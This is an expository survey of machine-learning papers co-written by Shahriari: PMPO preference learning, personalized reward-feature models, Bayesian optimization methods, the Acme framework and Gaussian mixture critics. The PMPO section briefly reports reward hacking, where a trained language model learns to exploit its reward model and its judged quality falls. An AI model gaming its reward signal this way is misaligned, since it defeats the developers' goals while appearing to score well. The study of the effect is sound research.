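Shahriari also co-wrote a paper on a method that needs neither quantiles nor pairs of answers. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, introduce PMPO, a preference-based descendant of the DeepMind algorithm MPO. It needs only a label on each answer, accepted or rejected, and maximizes

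α · E_accepted[log π(y)] − (1 − α) · E_rejected[log π(y)] − β · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The first term raises the probability of accepted answers, the second lowers the probability of rejected ones, and the third keeps the policy near the reference policy. The weight α balances the two kinds of feedback. Either kind can be missing, whereas DPO needs both an accepted and a rejected answer to the same prompt.

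The method starts from an ideal policy, which is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by its chance of success, then renormalized. If a fifth of the reference policy's answers always fail and the rest always succeed, the ideal policy drops the failures and makes the other answers a quarter more likely. Training on successes approaches this policy directly. Training on failures alone needs the KL term, because lowering the probability of bad answers doesn't determine which other answers should become more likely. This KL term averages over the reference policy's answers, whereas standard RLHF averages over the trained policy's answers, so it penalizes the trained policy for giving too little probability to any answer the reference policy would produce.

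A robot-stacking experiment shows how much rejected examples can add. Imitating all 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them bad, gave an average reward of 24. Adding the accepted examples raised the reward only to 26, while adding the rejected ones raised it to 77. Using both gave 93. Abdolmaleki and colleagues built the dataset to make this effect strong and say it may be weaker in more natural settings.

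In the language model experiments, they fine-tuned Gemma 2B on 500,000 prompts. The model produced four answers to each prompt, and a reward model ranked them. The top two counted as accepted and the bottom two as rejected. Learning from accepted answers alone is close to the forward-KL part of BOND, except that it uses the top two of four answers instead of the best of N. Like Best-of-2, it can at most double the probability of an excellent answer in one round. However, it reduces the probability of an answer at the tenth percentile to about 6 percent of its former value, compared with 20 percent for Best-of-2.

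The variant that used both signals learned fastest and was competitive with DPO, but it was also the quickest to hack the reward. Its win rate against the original model, with GPT-4 as an independent judge, rose at first, then dropped partway through training as the variant learned to exploit the reward model.

The BOND conjecture rests partly on BOND's use of ranks instead of raw scores. PMPO also used only the ranking of the four answers, but reward hacking still occurred. PMPO lacks BOND's extra emphasis on avoiding the worst answers, so the experiment does not show whether that emphasis would help.

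### Reward models for individual people

All these methods assume that a single ranking of answers is right for everyone. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), Barreto, Dumoulin, Shahriari and colleagues give the example of a subjective question on which 51 percent of people prefer one answer and 49 percent prefer the other. A model that always gives the majority's answer disappoints 49 percent of people every time, while one that gives each answer as often as people prefer it disappoints everyone about half the time.

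Their reward-feature model splits the reward into a shared part and a personal part. A neural network gives each answer a list of numbers, its features, and each person has a weight for every feature. The reward for person h is

r_h(x, y) = w_h1 · φ_1(x, y) + … + w_hd · φ_d(x, y)

where x is the prompt and the φ are the d features. Training learns the features from many people's rankings, so the data must record which rankings came from the same person. To adapt to someone new, the developer freezes the features and fits only the d weights, a simple logistic regression that works with little data. The theory in the paper favors collecting rankings from many people over collecting many rankings from each. With a fixed number of people, even unlimited rankings leave some error in how well the results carry over to others.

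The main experiments used simulated users. Barreto and colleagues defined 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs, and each user liked or disliked each property. They tested the reward-feature model on 500 users whose rankings were not in the training data. After ten rankings from a new user, the model predicted that user's other choices correctly about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, with the same ten rankings in their prompts, did no better than chance. Thirty rankings were enough for the reward-feature model to adapt well, and additional rankings improved it only slightly.

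They then used the personal reward model for Best-of-N sampling, with up to 40 answers per prompt from two sizes of Gemma 2. After 30 rankings, the model picked answers that the simulated users preferred to an ordinary reward model's choices, and its advantage grew with N. If a reward model reflects only average taste, a larger N selects more strongly for answers that suit the average user.

These simulations favored the method because each user's preferences were a weighted sum of features, as the model assumes, though the model still had to discover the features itself. In a more realistic test, eight or ten existing reward models, each trained on human preferences, stood in for groups of people. After 50 rankings, the reward-feature model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. Barreto and colleagues had first removed the examples on which the stand-ins mostly agreed, so the test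 contained more disagreement than the original data. They did not test the method with individual human users.

Personal rewards also make distillation harder. With Best-of-N sampling, a developer can change the weights for each user and rerank the same 40 answers. A policy trained with BOND has one ranking built in, so serving many users would require either a separate training run for each user or a policy that takes the user's weights as an input. Barreto and colleagues point to existing methods for the second option, which build a policy for any combination of known features, but they did not test them with their model.

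## Earlier work on Bayesian optimization and reinforcement learning

Before turning to language models, Shahriari co-wrote several papers on methods that spare users from having to guess things such as where to search or how large a reward can get.

### The Bayesian optimization loop

*Taking the Human Out of the Loop* (2016), a review by Shahriari, Swersky and colleagues, presents Bayesian optimization as a way to automate design choices. One of its examples is CPLEX, a scheduling and planning program with 76 adjustable parameters, far too many to tune by hand. In problems like this, no simple formula relates the settings to the result, and each test is slow and noisy, so the search must extract as much information as possible from every test.

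Bayesian optimization repeats four steps:

1. Choose the next input by maximizing an acquisition function, which scores how useful it would be to test each possible input.
2. Test that input and record the result.
3. Add the result to the data collected so far.
4. Update the surrogate model, a probabilistic model of the unknown function.

The surrogate model is often a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every input x. The standard deviation is small near inputs already tested and large far from them. A good acquisition function uses both numbers, so that the search tests inputs that look promising but also explores regions it knows little about. A common choice is expected improvement:

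EI(x) = (μ(x) − τ) · Φ(z) + σ(x) · φ(z), where z = (μ(x) − τ)/σ(x)

Here τ is the best result so far, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best accuracy so far is 80 percent. The model predicts 81 percent for input A, with a standard deviation of one point, and 75 percent for input B, with a standard deviation of ten points. A has an 84 percent chance of beating the current best and B only 31 percent, but the expected improvement is 1.1 points for A and 2.0 for B. Probability of improvement, an older acquisition function, would choose A. It tends to stay close to the best input found so far and can miss better ones elsewhere.

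Planning all the remaining tests together would be ideal but takes too much computation, so acquisition functions usually account for only the next test. They must also be quick to compute, because the algorithm evaluates them at many inputs for each real test.

Shahriari and colleagues conclude that the choice of surrogate model often matters far more than the choice of acquisition function. One reason is that the acquisition function relies entirely on the model's predictions. A Gaussian process has a length scale, which sets how far a result at one input affects predictions at others. Shahriari, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *An Entropy Search Portfolio for Bayesian Optimization*, point out that if the length scale is much too short, each test gives almost no information about nearby inputs, so the search has to cover the space one small region at a time. They therefore average over many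 plausible values of such parameters instead of picking one.

The review also covers problems where the result of a test is a person's opinion. In earlier work on computer animation, researchers used Bayesian optimization to show users animations with different settings and ask for feedback. Shahriari and colleagues explain that this works well because people can be very good at comparing examples even when they can't write down an objective that would produce the one they want. Preference-based training of language models is based on the same premise.

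### Gap-based exploration and the entropy search portfolio

Shahriari's thesis makes three contributions to Bayesian optimization. One is a gap-based exploration policy, inspired by a 2012 method by Gabillon and colleagues for finding the best of several options using noisy tests. The gap is the difference in value between an option and its best rival. Gap-based methods focus testing on the options that are hardest to rank.

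The thesis also includes the entropy search portfolio (ESP), which addresses the choice of acquisition function. No acquisition function works best on every problem, and the best one can change during a single search. A portfolio therefore takes a proposed input from each of several acquisition functions and picks one to test. An earlier portfolio, by Hoffman and colleagues (2011), favors acquisition functions whose past proposals turned out well. This can mislead the search if a function did well by chance or works well only at the start.

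ESP picks the proposal whose result is expected to leave the least uncertainty about where the optimum is, regardless of past performance. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when the location is certain and grows as more locations become plausible. If the optimum is equally likely to be in either of two places, the entropy is log 2, or 0.69 nats. A test that would show which place is correct reduces the entropy to zero, so ESP prefers it to a test that would leave both places equally likely, even if the first test will probably give a poor result. Best-of-N, by contrast, chooses among its candidates by score alone.

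ESP estimates the remaining entropy by simulation. It draws 500 plausible locations of the optimum from the surrogate model. For each proposal, it simulates five possible test results, updates a copy of the model with each one, and draws 1,000 random functions from each updated copy. The share of functions that are best at each location gives a probability distribution, and ESP averages the entropy of these distributions. Shahriari and colleagues repeated the simulation for ten sets of model parameters, dividing the 500 locations among them, so each proposal required 50,000 simulated functions. This is worthwhile only if a real test takes much more time or money than the simulation.

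They tested ESP on six problems, running each 25 times. Two were standard test functions, Branin and Hartmann 3. Two used mining data to search for the most copper in a Canadian mine or the most gold in South African soil. The last two were simulated control problems, one of which was to make a two-legged robot walk faster. ESP chose among expected improvement, probability of improvement and Thompson sampling, which draws one random function from the model and tests the input where that function is best.

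Of the three, expected improvement did best on Hartmann 3 and Thompson sampling did best on Branin. Probability of improvement did poorly on both but beat expected improvement on the gold data. ESP beat all three on Branin and the copper data, and did slightly better than them on the gold data. The paper is inconsistent about whether ESP also beat them on Hartmann 3. On the control problems, the 2011 portfolio did worse than picking a proposal at random, which supports the case against relying on past performance.

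Shahriari and colleagues then added nine strategies that proposed random inputs. This hurt the 2011 portfolio most on Hartmann 3, because some random proposals did well early on and the portfolio kept favoring them. ESP was almost unaffected there until its error was very small. On Branin, one bad run out of 25 worsened ESP's average.

### Searching beyond a fixed box

Standard Bayesian optimization searches inside a box, with a minimum and maximum for each parameter. If the user sets the box badly, the best input may lie outside it. Without a box, however, the search could go off toward infinity. Far from the data, a Gaussian process with a constant default prediction returns to that default with full uncertainty, so expected improvement, the acquisition function, stays above zero however distant the input is.

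In place of hard limits, Shahriari, Bouchard-Côté and de Freitas (2015), in *Unbounded Bayesian Optimization via Regularization*, require more improvement from inputs that are farther away. They replace the fixed target τ with

τ(x) = (1 + ξ(x)) · y⁺

where y⁺ is the best result so far, assumed to be positive, and ξ(x) grows with distance from a central point. In one version, ξ is zero within a radius R and grows beyond it. At a distance of 2R it equals 1, so an input there has to promise twice the best result so far before it counts as an improvement. A distant input can still win if the results near it are good enough, and the search can expand outward gradually.

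Lowering the surrogate model's default prediction as distance increases has nearly the same effect. In this form, the method works with any acquisition function based on a Gaussian process, including entropy search and Thompson sampling.

The user still has to supply an initial box. It determines the first inputs to test, the center and the radius, but doesn't limit the search afterward. Shahriari and colleagues chose not to learn the center and radius from the data, because the search could then become trapped around a local optimum.

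They compared this method with a fixed box and with a simpler one that doubles the box's volume at regular intervals. One test used the Hartmann functions, which have three and six inputs, and started from a randomly placed box with sides a fifth as long as those of the full search space. This box covers 0.8 percent of the space with three inputs and less than 0.01 percent with six, so it probably excludes the optimum. Both expanding methods beat the fixed box. Doubling fell behind the version with a radius as the number of inputs grew, perhaps because the same increase in volume adds less to each side. Nine doublings make each side eight times as long with three inputs but only 2.8 times as long with six.

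The other main test tuned four training parameters for two small neural networks that recognize handwritten digits: the learning rate, the momentum and the strengths of two penalties on the network's weights. The version with a radius improved accuracy over the fixed box by 20 percent on one network and almost 10 percent on the other. The fixed search could not try strengths below about 0.05 for either penalty because the initial box excluded them. The result shows that the method can recover from a badly placed box, but not that it always searches better. In the Hartmann tests, all the methods performed similarly when the box covered the whole space.

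### Acme: one agent at different scales

In reinforcement learning for games and robots, an agent takes many actions in a row, and the reward for an action may come much later. The usual aim is to maximize the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where γ is a number slightly below 1. Agents often need so much experience that researchers run many copies of a game or simulator at once. Turning a small prototype into such a system could mean rewriting the whole program, which made it harder to try new ideas or reproduce published results.

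*Acme* (Hoffman, Shahriari and colleagues, 2020) describes a software framework intended to solve this problem. Shahriari was one of four joint lead authors. Acme divides an agent into three main parts. Actors choose actions and record what happens, a replay system stores these experiences, and a learner draws batches of them to update the neural networks. The actors regularly fetch the latest policy from the learner.

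In a small experiment, all three parts run in one process and take turns. In a large one, the learner, the replay system and many actors run in separate processes, often on different machines. The code for acting and learning stays the same, because a companion program called Launchpad makes a request to another machine look like an ordinary function call. Researchers can also use the same design to train on a fixed dataset by removing the actors and giving the learner the stored data. The first public release included only the single-process agents. Hoffman and colleagues describe general support for distributed agents in a second version of the paper. Its longer author list includes Robert Dadashi, who was later the second author of BOND.

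Running the parts separately can change the results as well as the speed. If the learner gets ahead of the actors, it reuses old experiences more often, and if the actors get ahead, much of the new experience goes unused. Acme's replay system therefore includes a rate limiter, which makes whichever side is ahead wait for the other. To test this, Hoffman and colleagues ran D4PG, an algorithm for continuous control, in a single process and with two and four actors. On all but one very difficult task, the three versions performed almost equally well after the same number of actions, and the versions with more actors finished sooner.

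They also varied how many times the learner used each experience, with a default of 32. The best number depended on the task. When the task was to swing up a simple two-link pendulum, the learner did better the more it reused its data. On tasks with a simulated humanoid, 128 uses gave the fastest start but a worse final policy, and 512 made training unstable. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that old data is less useful for the humanoid because the value of a movement depends on what the policy does next. For example, letting the body fall forward is good only if the policy then brings a leg forward to support it.

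Acme still receives occasional updates. According to *Is google-deepmind/acme still actively maintained?* (2026), a page by the third-party tracker beam, the code last changed on September 16, 2026, and the project's activity is "stalling". The packaged version on PyPI's *dm-acme* page is 0.4.0, and the project's GitHub page carries a warning that things may break occasionally.

### MPO and the Gaussian mixture critic

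Acme includes maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MPO), which Abdolmaleki and colleagues introduced in 2018 and later developed into PMPO. MPO trains a policy together with a critic, a network that predicts the expected return Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. It samples actions from an older copy of the policy, π_old, and maximizes

E[exp(Q(s, a)/η) · log π(a|s)] − α · KL(π_old ‖ π)

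The first term makes each sampled action more likely, with a weight that grows exponentially with its predicted return. The second keeps the new policy close to the older copy. The exact solution of the RLHF objective uses the same kind of exponential weighting, but a reward model's score replaces the critic's prediction and a fixed reference policy replaces the older copy. MPO adjusts η and α automatically during training.

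MPO depends on the accuracy of its critic. An ordinary critic predicts only the average return, while a distributional critic predicts how likely each possible return is. The standard distributional critic, C51, assigns probabilities to 51 evenly spaced values between a minimum and a maximum that the user sets in advance. If the range is 0 to 1,000, the values are 20 apart. C51 cannot represent a return of 1,200 with these settings, and if all the returns in a task lie between 0 and 10, they fall between its first two values.

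In *Revisiting Gaussian mixture critics in off-policy reinforcement learning* (2022), joint first authors Shahriari and Abdolmaleki and their colleagues replace the 51 fixed values with a mixture of Gaussians, a weighted sum of several bell curves. The network outputs each curve's center, width and weight, so the distribution can move to where the returns are, and the user doesn't need to know their range.

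The critic learns from stored experiences, each consisting of a situation s, an action a, the reward r and the next situation s′. The current policy chooses a next action a′, usually its most likely one. An older copy of the critic then supplies N random returns z₁, …, z_N from its predicted distribution for s′ and a′. Adding the reward to each discounted return gives N possible returns for the original action, and the loss is

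−(1/N) · Σ log Z(r + γzᵢ | s, a)

where Z is the probability density that the critic being trained gives to each value. With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and a sampled return of 50, for example, training makes a return of 50.5 more likely. Apart from a constant, the loss estimates the forward KL divergence from the target distribution to the critic's. The main equation in the paper has an extra minus sign, but the pseudocode is correct.

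Shahriari and colleagues compared a mixture of five Gaussians with C51 on 25 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems, with ten runs per task. Both critics used MPO and the same network architecture. The mixture did about as well as C51 on most tasks and clearly better on the hardest, which involved a humanoid and a robotic arm. It also beat an ordinary critic on a selection of challenging tasks. Replacing MPO with another algorithm, DDPG, gave similar results.

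The suite uses standardized rewards and episode lengths, so one range suits C51 on every task. A badly chosen range for C51 therefore doesn't explain the mixture's better results on hard tasks. However, the experiments leave out tasks whose range of returns is unknown, where the mixture should be most useful.

It may seem surprising that a distributional critic helps at all, since MPO uses only the average of the predicted distribution. To find out why, Shahriari and colleagues studied a critic with a single Gaussian, whose loss has a simple form:

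(μ − m)²/σ² + s²/σ² + log σ²

Here μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation, and m and s are those of the target. An ordinary critic's loss is (μ − m)². The Gaussian version differs in two ways that could help. It gives less weight to errors where the predicted spread is large, so an error counts 1/100 as much at σ = 10 as at σ = 1. Learning to predict σ also changes the features the network learns, because the predictions of μ and σ share most of its layers.

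They tested these explanations separately on four difficult tasks, with five runs each. Reweighting the errors without the shared features sometimes made learning fail badly. The shared features alone helped on three of the four tasks. Only combining the two matched the full single-Gaussian critic. It is still not known why predicting the spread leads to more useful features.

The critic is not guaranteed to converge to the true distribution. For some measures of distance between distributions, each exact update brings any two estimates closer together by a fixed factor, so repeated updates converge. This property is called contraction. The loss used here lacks it, though it worked well in the experiments.

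The mixture has its own settings. The number of Gaussians made little difference, although the humanoid tasks seemed to need more than one. The initial width mattered more, and the robotic arm tasks needed a very small one. Critics based on quantiles also avoid fixing the range in advance, but Shahriari and colleagues left a comparison with them to future work.
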